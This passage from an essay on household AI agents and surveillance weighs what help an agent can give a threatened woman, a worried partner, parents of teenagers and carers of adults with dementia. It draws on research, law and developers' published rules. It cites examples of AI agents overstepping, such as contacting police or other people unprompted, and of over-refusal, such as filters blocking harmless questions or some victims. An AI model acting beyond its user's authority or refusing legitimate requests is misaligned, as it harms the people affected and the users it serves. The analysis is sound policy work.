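Other states have refused to make an exception for parents. In *State v. Christensen* (2004), a mother in Washington state listened through the speaker on a cordless phone's base while her 14-year-old daughter talked to her boyfriend, a robbery suspect. Washington requires the consent of everyone on a call, and its Supreme Court ruled that the mother could not testify about what she had heard.

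Vicarious consent is a poor justification for an always-on agent's recordings, even where courts accept the doctrine. The father in New York had heard a threat before he decided to record, but a parent who tells an agent to transcribe all of a teenager's calls has decided in advance that recording every one is necessary, including a friend's call about her own parents' divorce.

### What parental-control apps do

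For *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (2017), Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues installed 75 Android apps meant to keep teenagers safe online, listed what each could do, and counted 382 instances of 42 features. Of these, 89% served parental control, nearly all of it monitoring or restriction, and 11% helped teenagers regulate themselves, for example by showing them their own activity or letting them call for help. Fewer than 1% supported discussion between parent and child. Apps that monitored a teenager's activity usually gave parents the details, such as the text of each message, and rarely just a summary.

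In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues searched 29,272 Google Play reviews of parental control apps for ones written by children, and found 736, covering 37 apps. Of these, 76% gave one star. The children's average rating was 1.8 stars, against 3.7 for the remaining reviews, most of them presumably by parents. Children complained most often that the apps were too restrictive, and next most often that the apps invaded their privacy. Some also thought their parents were using an app to avoid talking to them.

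People who post reviews tend to have strong opinions, and a child's dislike of a rule doesn't show that the rule is wrong. One developer advertised its bad reviews from children: "We think these negative reviews are proof that TeenSafe works." But 21% of the reviews gave three stars or more, so the children weren't against all limits. Some of these children said an app had helped them control their own phone use or had kept them safe, and others liked being able to negotiate.

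Designers can improve parental control apps without giving up on safety. *Protection or Punishment?* (Wang and Zhao, 2021) compared 58 apps and found that they differed mainly in how finely parents could adjust them, how much they showed the child, and whether they helped parent and child communicate. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) describes an app called Co-oPS, in which parents and teenagers review each other's apps and privacy permissions. In a laboratory study with 19 pairs, the teenagers showed little interest in checking their parents' phones, so monitoring can remain unequal even when an app lets both sides do it.

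Parental-control apps can also expose children's data to other companies. Feal, Calciati and colleagues (2020) tested 46 of these apps in *Angel or Devil?* and found that 72% shared data with companies that their privacy policies didn't mention. It is unclear how many sent personal information without appropriate consent, because the paper's abstract gives 34% and its introduction gives 67%. Apps from outside the official store can be worse. Of the 20 that Maier and colleagues examined, half had no privacy policy and three sent sensitive data without encryption. An AI agent that reads a teenager's messages would hold more revealing material than most of these apps.

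### Whether monitoring reduces harm

The best overview is by Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023), in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*. They searched for studies published between 2010 and early 2021 and kept 40, of which 30 reported some outcome. Many reported more than one kind:

| Reported outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| Benefits, such as less exposure to sexual content or cyberbullying | 17 |
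| No change | 12 |
| Lost opportunities, such as weaker digital skills | 6 |
| Harms, such as family conflict or distrust | 8 |

Benefits are the most common result in the table, but they were generally small. In one European survey, parental filters explained less than 0.5% of the variation in children's exposure to sexual content. Twenty of the 30 studies were surveys, which can show that two things occur together but not that one causes the other. If monitored children get into less trouble, monitoring may have protected them, or cautious parents may have cautious children. Parents also often start monitoring after something has gone wrong, which can make monitoring look harmful. Stoilova and colleagues found only one experiment, in which control software alone didn't reduce risk among adolescent girls who had been maltreated.

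Following the same teenagers over time is a better way to separate cause from coincidence, because it shows whether changes in monitoring go with changes in behavior. *Evaluating longitudinal relationships between parental monitoring and substance use* (Alexander, Freis and colleagues, 2023) followed 670 twins, aged 14 to 17 at the start, for up to two years. The twins reported their drinking and cannabis use about once a week, and every two months they reported how much their parents knew about their lives. At the start, teenagers whose parents knew more used less alcohol and cannabis, with correlations of −0.24 to −0.29, or about 6–8% of the variation. But changes in what parents knew weren't significantly correlated with changes in substance use. The study may have missed a small effect, and it doesn't cover younger children or families in crisis, but it gives little support to the idea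 that more monitoring would have reduced drinking.

How parents learn about their children's lives also matters. Alexander and colleagues describe Swedish research by Kerr and Stattin, who found that what teenagers chose to tell their parents predicted delinquency better than parents' surveillance did. Similarly, *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* reports that teenagers' own disclosure was the strongest predictor of what parents knew. Parents' rules helped prevent crime, but questioning had no protective effect and could make things worse where the relationship was poor. However, *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* found that when parents asked more than usual, their children also told them more, and the reverse. A parent's question may start a conversation, but the parent has less reason to ask if an AI agent monitoring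 the teenager has already found the answer.

*Exploring the Impact of Perceived Parental Oversight on Problematic Smartphone Use* linked restrictions to less problematic phone use at ages 10 to 12 but found them less effective at 15 to 18. Older teenagers resist more and are better at getting around controls.

None of this shows that ordinary, open monitoring does much damage. In the Dutch survey, 65.7% of parents tracked their child's location, and only about a quarter of the teenagers thought this was not okay. Boele and colleagues found no link between how often parents tracked location and the teenagers' anxiety, depression or sense of autonomy. Parents who tracked more often did describe themselves as more overprotective and saw the world as more dangerous. This was a single survey, so it can't show whether tracking calms such parents or makes them more fearful. It also didn't ask about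 reading messages, which most teenagers would probably mind more.

### Alerts about suicide

The strongest argument for letting software read a teenager's messages is that it may find something nobody else knows. Earlier research suggests that 35–43% of young people who have harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts never tell their parents. In *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 American parents soon after MMGuardian, an AI monitoring app, alerted them about their child. For 32%, the alert was the first sign that the child might be at risk. About 72% said it had brought them closer to the child. Common responses included telling the child they loved them and asking to hear more.

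For the parents who had known nothing, such an alert could justify a great loss of privacy. But the study can't show how often the alerts were right or whether they prevented any harm. The company keeps its method secret, and nobody has validated it independently. The researchers recruited parents through the app, left out those who weren't worried by the alert, and didn't survey the children.

The arithmetic is more favorable here than it was for dangerous partners. The same illustrative detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 20% of US high school students say they have seriously considered suicide. If the detector looked for these students, 82% of its flags would be right (180 of 220 per 1,000 students). If it looked only for students in danger this week, and they made up 2%, just 27% of its flags would be right. That may still be accurate enough for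 a parent to start a gentle conversation, but it doesn't justify taking away the phone, which might be how the teenager reaches the friend she confides in.

### What parents can see in AI products

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager whose chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother, had sued the company. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice, memory and image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of model training. The teenager also gets stricter content limits.

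The parent can't read the conversations. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that a teenager may be in acute distress, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent by email, text or phone notification, with enough information to act on but not the chat itself. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent then gets a notice. These controls give a 15-year-old more privacy than most of the apps in the 2017 study would have, but a parent who suspects something less acute, such as an early eating disorder, may learn nothing from them.

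In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behavior and account details, so that teenagers whose parents hadn't set anything up would also get the stricter limits. Other companies have changed the product itself. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in early 2026 while it prepared a new version with parental controls. Removing a risky feature protects children without anybody reading their messages, including children whose parents aren't paying attention. It also takes away conversations that some teenagers valued.

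All these controls cover what a teenager says to a company's own chatbot. They don't stop a parent from giving a general-purpose agent the password to the teenager's email. A developer that hides a teenager's chats from her parents should therefore decide whether its agent may open her other accounts at their request.

### What 13 families wanted from an agent

In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) asked 13 American parents and their children, aged 13 to 15, what they would want from household agents. The researchers interviewed each person separately, then brought each pair back a week later for a two-hour design session. The families imagined safety as part of three familiar roles (household manager, tutor and family therapist), and none wanted a dedicated safety agent.

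| | Parents | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| What agents may see | Only what a task needs, under settings the family understands | Generally more open, partly because they expected an agent not to judge them |
| What agents may tell | A child's confidences can stay private unless a serious risk emerges | They wanted to talk to the agent first, then tell their parents in their own way |
| Who decides | The family, after talking face to face | The family, after talking face to face |

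Parents and children agreed more than the research on existing apps would suggest, but not on everything. One mother wanted mental-health screening because there was a lot about her son's "inner world" that she wouldn't know. Another wanted an alert if her child used her shopping account to buy beer. When one mother suggested that her 13-year-old son could confide in an AI, he called the idea stupid.

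Wen and colleagues used these sessions to design a "duty to disclose". Suppose a girl tells the therapist agent that she has been hurting herself. The agent explains that her parents need to know and helps her prepare to tell them. If she hasn't told them within an agreed period, the agent tells them itself and lets her know. In an emergency, it tells them at once. Each agent keeps a separate memory, so the household manager can't see what she told the therapist unless she agrees.

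This is a better model than silent monitoring because the girl knows the rule before she speaks and has a chance to raise the problem herself first. But a teenager who knows that mentioning self-harm triggers a report may never mention it. In the researchers' example, the household manager also checks a teenager's email and class forum for hurtful rumors, so the monitoring is still extensive. The study involved 13 mostly comfortable families imagining products they hadn't used. Parents and children planned in the same room, so a teenager who feared her father would have been unlikely to say so.

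### When the parent is the danger

In the duty-to-disclose design, parents set the threshold for reports and receive them. That works for most families. But if a girl's stepfather abuses her, the agent could tell him that she has started to talk about it. An agent that reports "sensitive content" could similarly expose a gay teenager to parents who would throw him out. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* notes that foster children often have no engaged parent. A safeguard that relies on one doesn't protect those children.

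Parents can fairly reply that such cases are a minority, while strangers who groom or blackmail children online are a danger in any family. Parents are also the ones who have to deal with the consequences. Many teenagers don't object to supervision, and some want more of it. Among 519 adolescents in *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?*, depending on the area of life, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, and between 8.5% and 23.8% thought their parents should do so less. The teenagers who wanted more monitoring were also more likely to take risks and told their parents less, so neglect may be as serious a problem as control.

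Developers can protect both groups. An agent can leave a child's contact with helplines, doctors and child-protection services out of what parents see, much as General Comment 25 would exempt counseling services from any need for parental consent. It can let a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, to receive alerts. If what she has written suggests that a parent is hurting her, the alert should go to trained people outside the home. A false accusation could badly harm an innocent parent, so those people should look into the alert before anyone acts on it.

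### Adults who need care

An adult with dementia may need as much protection as a child, but in England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people aged 16 or over can make their own decisions. Others must give them all practicable help to decide before concluding that they can't, and an unwise decision doesn't prove that someone lacks capacity. Capacity also depends on the decision. A man who can no longer manage his savings may still be able to decide whether to carry a GPS tracker.

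If someone can't decide for himself whether to be monitored, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. The rule of least restrictive means is based on this idea and requires the mildest measure that would work. For a woman with dementia who has twice got lost at night, that might be a chime on the front door. If her husband sleeps through it, the next step would be a device that alerts him only when she leaves the house after dark, well before tracking her all day. Tracking can also be the milder choice if it lets a woman go for an afternoon walk when her family would otherwise lock the door.

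American courts can appoint a guardian to make some or all of an adult's decisions. Because guardianship removes so many rights, a 2017 model law allows it only when no less restrictive alternative would meet the person's needs. Only a few states have adopted that law. One alternative to guardianship is supported decision-making, in which adults make their own decisions with help from people they trust, who explain the options and help them communicate. In 2013, a Virginia judge heard the case of Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old woman with Down syndrome whose mother and stepfather wanted guardianship over her. She wanted to live with two friends who employed her. The judge made the friends her guardians for only one year and told them to help her make her own decisions.

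When a mother is losing her ability to make decisions, an AI agent could help her decide whether to accept a tracker. It could explain the tracker in simple words, ask her again on a better day, and keep a record of what she said while she could still decide. But it could also steer her toward the answer preferred by her son, who pays for the agent, so someone other than the son should sometimes check the record.

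The evidence that monitoring helps people with dementia is mixed. In 2015, Øderud and colleagues reported on 208 Norwegians with dementia who used GPS devices. They concluded that the devices helped them stay active outdoors and reassured their families, but the study had no comparison group. In a much stronger test published in 2021, Howard and colleagues randomly assigned 495 people with dementia in England to a full package of assistive technology and remote monitoring or to a basic one with items such as smoke alarms. Over two years, the full package didn't significantly delay the move into residential care, and it didn't measurably reduce the strain on family carers. This suggests that families shouldn't expect more monitoring to keep someone at home longer. But the packages varied with each person's needs, so the trial doesn't show that a tracker is useless to somebody who gets lost.

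Cameras are harder to justify because they record so much that is unrelated to the danger. Families sometimps put one in a nursing-home room because they suspect abuse that the resident may be unable to report. In a 2019 study by Berridge, Halpern and Levy, staff surveyed at 273 American care facilities thought cameras might deter abuse but worried about residents' privacy and dignity, since cameras also film residents being washed and changed. Texas, which has regulated these cameras since 2001, requires a sign at the door and the consent of any roommate, who can insist that the camera point away from her. An agent with a camera in a shared home could follow the same rules for a visiting nurse or a grandchild.

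Relatives also misjudge what older people want. Berridge and Wetle interviewed older Americans and their adult children for a 2020 study. They found that the children were keener on tracking and sensors than their parents were. The children also underestimated their parents' ability to understand the technology, a mistake many could have avoided by asking them.

### What carries over to partners

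The worried man can follow some of the same practices. He can tell his partner what the agent can see, as a good parent tells a teenager. A parent might turn on location sharing for a particular risk, such as a first solo train journey, and a couple can do the same for a late drive home. Jenny Hatch's guardianship ended after a year, and parental authority normally ends at 18. He and his partner can also agree on a date when the sharing stops unless both renew it.

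A parent may overrule a seven-year-old who objects, and a guardian may sometimes overrule an adult, but he has no such authority over his partner. No court has given it to him, and living with her doesn't create it. If she refuses to share her location, her refusal settles the matter, even if her reasons seem foolish to him. If he believes she can no longer make decisions for herself, he should ask a doctor, and if necessary a court, to assess her. His agent can help him find a doctor, but it shouldn't track her based on his own diagnosis.

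An agent must also guard against a man who says that his partner is his daughter, since apps sold for monitoring children have often ended up on partners' phones. OpenAI's approach offers some protection because the other person has to accept the link, can see that it exists and can end it. A developer could also check that the other person is a minor. A man who passed the link off as a family feature would then have to get his partner to accept it and also get the software to accept her as a minor.

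## Limits that keep protection from becoming control

A woman whose former partner has threatened her and a man who worries about his partner may both ask an agent to find out where another adult is. Each gives safety as the reason and would rather the other person didn't find out. Good limits would let the agent do a great deal for her and much less for him, even though it can't verify either story.

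### When one person may defend another

An agent that protects its user from someone else is defending another person, and courts have long dealt with defenders who misread what they saw. In *People v. Young* (1962), a New York man saw two men struggling with a teenager and went to help the teenager. The two men were plainclothes detectives making an arrest, and one of them was hurt. New York's highest court reinstated the man's assault conviction, reasoning that anyone who steps into a fight takes the risk of being wrong. New York later changed its law, and most American states now excuse a defender whose mistake was reasonable. The newer rule is fairer to someone who has a few seconds to decide, but a household agent usually has time to ask a question or try something milder, so it should have to meet a higher standard.

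Philosophers commonly set three conditions for harming one person in defense of another. The person harmed must be liable to the harm, meaning they have lost some of their usual protection against it. In Jeff McMahan's influential account, people become liable by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. The harm must also be necessary, so the defender has to choose the mildest means that would work. Finally, the harm must be proportionate to what it prevents.

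The woman's former partner has made himself liable to some intrusion by threatening her. Her agent may still intrude only in ways that are necessary and proportionate, which rules out reading his emails to his doctor. The worried man's partner hasn't threatened anyone, so she isn't liable to any intrusion. She is also the person he says he wants to protect, and a competent adult can turn down protection.

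John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passerby may seize him and pull him back. If harm is only possible, not certain, Mill thought the passerby should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child or can't think clearly. By this reasoning, the worried man may warn his partner that the roads are icy but may not track her in case she drives on them.

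An agent that hears only one side of a quarrel will often be unsure who is liable. But the threatened woman can change her locks and save the threats she receives without taking anything her former partner has a right to, so both steps would be acceptable even if she had misjudged him.

### Testing six limits

These principles and the laws on agency, recording and tracking suggest six limits:

- The agent does nothing that would be unlawful for the user to do.
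- It uses only the accounts, devices and places over which the user has authority.
- It doesn't monitor another adult without that person's consent, or a teenager without the teenager's knowledge.
- It strengthens the user's own defenses before seeking power over the other person.
- It monitors someone only for a specific danger, in proportion to that danger and until a fixed date.
- It leaves contact with outsiders to the user, except in an emergency.

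Obeying the law is the easiest limit to defend, because legislators have already debated the law in public. But the law permits a lot of controlling behavior, such as texting a user's wife every hour to ask where she is. This limit can also hurt victims, because an assistant that is unsure about a state's recording law may refuse to record a threatening call even when recording it would be legal.

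Limiting the agent to the user's own authority stops it from opening a partner's mailbox with a saved password. It does much less to restrict its use of joint accounts, family photos and the doorbell camera, which may be enough to reconstruct her week. A further limit comes from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people first shared it. A woman who puts her evening class on the family calendar expects her partner to use it for planning dinner, not to have an agent compare it with her card payments to check whether she went. But the agent has to guess what people expected, so it will sometimes refuse an innocent question.

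Requiring consent would protect the worried man's partner better than only telling her she is being monitored, as long as she can refuse without punishment. But if all monitoring required consent, a violent man could veto the camera on his victim's front door. The requirement should therefore apply to watching how another adult lives, not to recording what that person does to the user.

A user's defenses include locks, alarms, a safe way out, a helpline and a court order. Most of these do little harm even if the user is lying. A smart lock is an exception, because a man can use it to lock his partner in or out of her own home. The agent shouldn't operate a lock in a way that stops another resident from leaving or coming back.

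A serious complaint about relying on such defenses is that they leave all the work to the victim. She changes her route, her phone number and perhaps her job, while the person threatening her carries on as before. A protective order shifts some of the burden to him, and a judge decides whether he deserves it. The agent should therefore help her apply for one early, as well as giving her advice about locks.

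To satisfy the requirement of necessity, the agent should be able to state what danger it is looking for and when it will stop. It can do this if the user asks, "Tell me if he comes to my door before the hearing on the 14th," but not if the user only asks, "Make sure she's safe." This limit isn't enough on its own, because a user can make up a danger, but it does prevent monitoring that starts after one bad evening from continuing for years.

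The sixth limit prevents irreversible mistakes, such as sending an armed brother to the wrong man. But the limit could lead to a death if the user is unconscious. An emergency exception should therefore apply when there is direct evidence of violence and the user can't respond, or when she has given instructions for that situation in advance.

### Developers' published rules

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. It released the current version on October 29, 2026. This version organizes the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect. Those people could include a user's partner as well as the user.

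In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The examples in the earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), therefore still help show how the rules would work in a home.

Its privacy rule requires models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. In one example, a model gives out a mayor's office number but not her personal cell phone number. Neither users nor developers can override this root-level rule. However, a model may transform or analyze material that the user supplies directly, and should assume that the user has the right to supply it. The example given is harmless, with a model turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet with phone numbers. A man who pastes in his partner's messages and asks for a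 summary could benefit from the same exception. He would have a weaker case if he told an agent to fetch the messages, because the exception covers only information the user supplies and doesn't extend to actions.

The 2025 rule on side effects resembles the limits of necessity and proportion. It requires models to keep their actions proportionate to the objective and to prefer ones that are reversible and cause little disruption, including to "non-users". But Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has moved this rule from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. According to an AI model he consulted, the move changes nothing functionally, given what users could already do. It still matters in principle for a user's partner, because the person who can waive the rule may be the one she needs protection from. The root-level rules would still apply to her case. The new version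 explains those rules with more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private information, and less on preventing physical harm. The new version also bars models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act.

In 2025, OpenAI took much the same position on contacting outsiders as the sixth limit. In one example, a user is frightened because someone is hanging around outside her home late at night and won't leave. The approved answer tells her to call emergency services. An answer in which the model contacts the police itself is labeled "Overstepping". Likewise, a model may advise a user about a dispute with a peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative. These rules are sensible when the user is awake and able to make a phone call, but an agent that watches a door all night also needs a rule for when the user is asleep or unable to call.

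The same document requires every grant of autonomy to have a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope. This would interrupt an open-ended order to keep someone safe. However, the user and the assistant agree on the scope between themselves. OpenAI's sample record has fields for permitted tools, cost and an end time, but no separate field for other people's consent.

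OpenAI also tells models not to decide whether to refuse by asking about a user's intent. That seems right for partner tracking, since a dishonest user would give the same answer as a sincere one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation" or intent, which is a good reason to base the limits on what the agent does. It also describes the Spec as partly a target, so a published rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

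Microsoft is at an earlier stage. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft about keeping humans in control, which the company intends to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bans certain actions, and Microsoft has asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

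THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In a home, this could stop an agent from using photos to work out a woman's location after she had turned off location sharing, but only if the rules treated her refusal as binding. "Human control" doesn't specify which human, so it could also mean control by the husband who instructs the agent. Microsoft could clarify this, since the draft is still open to revision.

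Microsoft's separate code for customers of its AI services clearly makes them responsible for giving all the notices and obtaining all the consents that the law requires, including for third-party data. It adds little where the law doesn't require consent.

### Building the limits into software

Written rules are more reliable when software outside the model enforces them. OpenAI already runs a separate check before Dots act, and lets users set custom rules. A developer could use a similar check to protect people who aren't users. Each of the main safeguards has a drawback and can fail.

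| Safeguard | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate permission for data about other people | More prompts, and some harmless questions go unanswered | The agent infers the same facts from data it may use |
| Visible notice | It may warn a thief or a violent man | The person knows about the monitoring but can't refuse it |
| A log the monitored person can read | It reveals some of the user's activity | The user controls her phone or her account |
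| Monitoring that expires | Protection may lapse at a bad moment | People renew it from habit or under pressure |
| A filter that distinguishes requester from target | It blocks some victims | The user lies about who is in danger |

Permissions have to depend on the user's question, not just on whether a file is "his" or "hers", because one calendar entry may concern both people. "When does our train leave?" and "Where was she on Tuesday?" may draw on the same calendar, but only the second is a request for another person's movements. A small program could check for such requests before the agent retrieves anything.

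Bagdasarian and colleagues built a related system, AirGapAgent, in 2024. One model selects the data that a task needs, and the model that talks to outsiders never sees the rest. The system was designed to protect the user's data from outsiders, but a household version would have to protect other people's data from the user. That is harder, because the user can keep rewording the question. A man who can't get an answer about Tuesday may ask for Tuesday's payments from the joint account, which he is entitled to see.

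It is easier to notify people when a gadget is tracking them than when software is. Since 2024, iPhones and Android phones have been able to warn people when an unknown Bluetooth tracker moves with them. An agent that pieces together someone's movements gives off no signal for a phone to detect, so the developer would have to notify that person. The developer would need a reliable way to reach them, and the user might supply a false address.

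Some companies have replaced warnings to people being tracked with identity checks and penalties for the tracker's owner. In 2023, the tracker company Tile let customers hide their trackers from its scanning feature to help catch thieves. Customers had to prove their identity and accept a $1 million penalty if a court convicted them of stalking with the device. The penalty may deter some people, but a woman whose phone doesn't detect the tracker may never know to report it.

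A log for the monitored person should list when the agent looked up information about her and what kind, but not the results. Otherwise, anyone who got hold of her phone could trace her movements. The log should cover only monitoring that requires her consent. If it also covered the threatened woman's evidence, a violent man could see exactly what she had gathered against him.

Filters such as the one Tan and colleagues tested are designed to identify whether a user is the manipulator or the victim. A household agent can rely less on that judgment if it first checks what the user is asking it to do. It should refuse to open someone else's account whichever role the user claims, but it can save a message the user received in either case.

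### The woman whose former partner has threatened her

Suppose he has written that she'll regret leaving him and that he knows when she gets home. Her agent should first save the original messages with the date, time and sender, along with the whole conversation, including her replies. A cropped screenshot makes it easier for his lawyer to argue that she left something out. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a message in court must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. Most states have a similar rule.

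The agent can also calculate a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. If the hash still matches a year later, the file hasn't changed since the agent saved it. A matching hash doesn't prove that the message was genuine to begin with, so she should also keep the phone. The copies should be kept in an account he has never used, with a password he couldn't guess.

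Alongside the messages, the agent can keep a dated list of incidents, with witnesses and police reference numbers. It should separate what happened from what it suspects. An entry such as "A man rang the bell at 2:10 and stayed for six minutes" is useful in court. If the agent instead records a guess, such as "He came to attack her", and the man turns out to be a lost delivery driver, the mistake will damage her credibility. When the camera may have recorded her former partner, the agent should ask her whether it is him and not rely on face recognition.

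She shouldn't have to read every message herself. The agent can mute him, file what he sends and interrupt her only when he makes a new threat or suggests that he's coming. It may misread a veiled threat, so she or someone she trusts should look through the file regularly. It should never answer him, because an automatic reply could reveal that she is awake, and his lawyer might use it to argue that she welcomed the contact.

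Most American states let her record his calls to her. California is stricter, but it lets a victim record her own calls to obtain evidence she reasonably believes relates to domestic violence. It also lets someone seeking a domestic-violence restraining order record the abuser as evidence for the court. The agent should record only his conversations with her and stop when he hangs up. Letting his calls go to voicemail is often better, because he records the threat himself and she doesn't have to talk to him.

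She may also need to know whether he is nearby. Her agent can alert her when he appears at her door, and it should tell her at once if he texts that he is outside her office. It can also check whether her own phone, car or old family plan is still sharing her location with him. He may notice if she shuts anything off, so the agent can explain the risks before she does.

If a woman fears a man, her assistant shouldn't log into his accounts to find him or lie to a mutual friend to get his location. Logging in is illegal in many places, and a failed attempt might warn him that she is looking. In some countries, a court can arrange for her to be warned when he is near. Since 2009, Spanish courts have ordered some men to wear a GPS device while the woman they endangered carries a matching unit. If the man comes too close, a monitoring center alerts her and the police. A judge weighs the evidence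 first, and the woman gets a warning without being able to follow his movements the rest of the time. But in 2025, Spain's public prosecutors reported that a change of contractor had made older tracking data unavailable for months, which contributed to acquittals and dropped cases.

The case is harder if his phone still shares its location with hers because he forgot to turn sharing off. She can lawfully look at it, and he has little ground to complain because he threatened her. But a stalker could have the same access and tell the same story. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to hide the map and alert her only when he comes within a few hundred yards of her home or workplace.

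The alert should be tied to those fixed places, not to her phone. If it followed the phone, a stalker pretending to be a victim could drive around town until it went off, then repeat this from other directions to find the woman he was looking for. The agent should also refuse frequent changes to the list of places, or he could enter the address of every shelter in the city.

If her former partner is breaking the glass at two in the morning, the agent should wake her and offer to call the police. She may want it to call without asking if she doesn't respond. The Apple Watch does something similar if its wearer falls hard and then stays still for about a minute. It sounds an alarm during a countdown, then calls emergency services unless the wearer cancels. That trigger is narrow, but dispatchers in Colorado ski areas still received many false calls in the winter of 2022–23, after Apple added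 a similar feature for car crashes. The woman's agent should therefore tell the police that the call is automated, give the address and describe only what the camera shows. It shouldn't shout threats at him through the doorbell.

### Why the worried man gets a different answer

Neither user can track another adult's live location without that adult's consent. The woman still gets much more help, because she faces a specific danger and most of what she needs comes from her own home and the messages sent to her.

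| Request | Threatened woman | Worried man |
|---|---|---|
| Save messages | Yes, everything he sends her | Yes, but only what his partner sends to him |
| Watch the front door | Alert her when her former partner appears | Don't report when his partner comes and goes |
| Show a live location | No, but help her go to the police or a court | Only if his partner starts the sharing and can stop it |
| Keep it secret | Yes, for evidence and door alerts | No |
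| Respond to an emergency | Wake her and offer to call the police | Help him report his partner missing |

If the man's partner had threatened to stab him, he should get the same help as the woman, because the difference has nothing to do with gender.

Because he hasn't named a danger, the agent should begin by suggesting that he talk to his partner. It can help him write a message saying that he worries when she drives home late and asking what would suit her. She might choose something like Apple's Check In, which she would start herself. It notifies a contact she chooses when she arrives, and shares her location only if her journey stalls and she doesn't answer a prompt. If his worry is sincere, this would relieve it on a snowy night without showing him where she goes at other times.

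She may also say no. The agent should then tell him it won't track her, and it shouldn't ask her again every evening until she gives in.

He may have a real emergency one day. Suppose she left work at six for a 20-minute drive through a snowstorm, and by midnight she still isn't home and her phone is off. The agent can help him call the police and nearby hospitals, and give officers her license plate and usual route. US phone companies can disclose a phone's location to the police in an emergency. The police can then find her without giving him access that he would keep after she was safe. If she has left him, they can confirm that she is alive without telling him where she is.

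### The parent and the 15-year-old

The parent has authority that the worried man lacks, so the agent can do some things even if the teenager objects, but she should still know what the agent sees. Sharing her location during a late journey is easy to justify. Reading all her messages "for signs of harm" isn't, because it isn't a response to any particular danger and it exposes everything her friends tell her.

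Suppose the parent then sees a message on the family tablet in which a stranger demands money and threatens to publish an intimate picture of the girl. Because this danger is specific and serious, the agent can save the account name and the demands, help the family report the stranger, and watch that conversation for two weeks. It doesn't need to open her chat with her best friend. It also shouldn't copy or forward the picture, since possessing or sharing a sexual image of a 15-year-old can be a crime even for someone trying to help. Above all, the parent should tell her that she isn't in trouble, because if she expects punishment, she may pay the stranger instead of asking for help.

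If the two weeks pass without incident, the monitoring stops. The parent can extend it for a new reason, such as another message from the same person, but not because the first two weeks were reassuring.

### What the limits cost people in danger

Some victims will be worse off under these limits. Police may arrive late or not at all, and judges refuse orders they should grant. Even a protective order may not stop a determined man. Logan and colleagues reported in 2009 that half of the 213 Kentucky women they followed with such orders experienced no violations over six months. Abuse generally declined for the others, but the study had no comparison group of women without orders. A woman whose order has already failed might reasonably want to know where her abuser is every minute.

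The case for refusing her rests on what other people would do with the same feature. Let s be the share of requesters who are abusers, b the benefit to a genuine victim and d the damage when an abuser gets the same help. Helping everyone does more good than harm if

(1 − s) × b > s × d

In Tabassum and colleagues' forum data, 8% of the questions came from apparent abusers. If the same share of an assistant's users were abusers, helping everyone would be worthwhile as long as the damage from helping an abuser was less than 11.5 times the benefit of helping a genuine user. Saving received messages passes this test easily, because it does almost no damage. Providing someone's live location probably fails, because the damage could be a killing, while the benefit is only the extra safety that a map adds to door alerts, a court order and the police. The share of abusers is also likely to be higher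 than 8% among people who ask for a live location, though nobody has measured it. If it were 50%, helping would be worthwhile only if the damage was smaller than the benefit.

So an abuser who claims to be the victim will often get help, but mostly help that he can't use to find or control anyone. The limits can't remove every risk. He might save only his partner's angry replies, without what provoked them, and show them to a judge. This is another reason for the agent to keep whole conversations, with both sides' messages.

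Giving notice can also get someone killed. A woman who still lives with a violent man can't safely have an agent that announces it is collecting evidence or displays a shelter's number on the kitchen tablet, so the limits don't require notice when a user records what another person does to her. The agent should keep her alerts off shared screens and let her start a recording with an ordinary-looking button. The man may become more violent if he finds the recording, so she should first talk to a domestic-violence advocate, who can help her decide whether recording is worth the risk.

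The worried man could claim that notifying his partner would make her violent toward him. If that's true, his agent can secretly save her threats and help him leave. That still doesn't entitle him to follow her around town, since people who fear someone mostly need distance from them.

### Whether refusing is paternalistic

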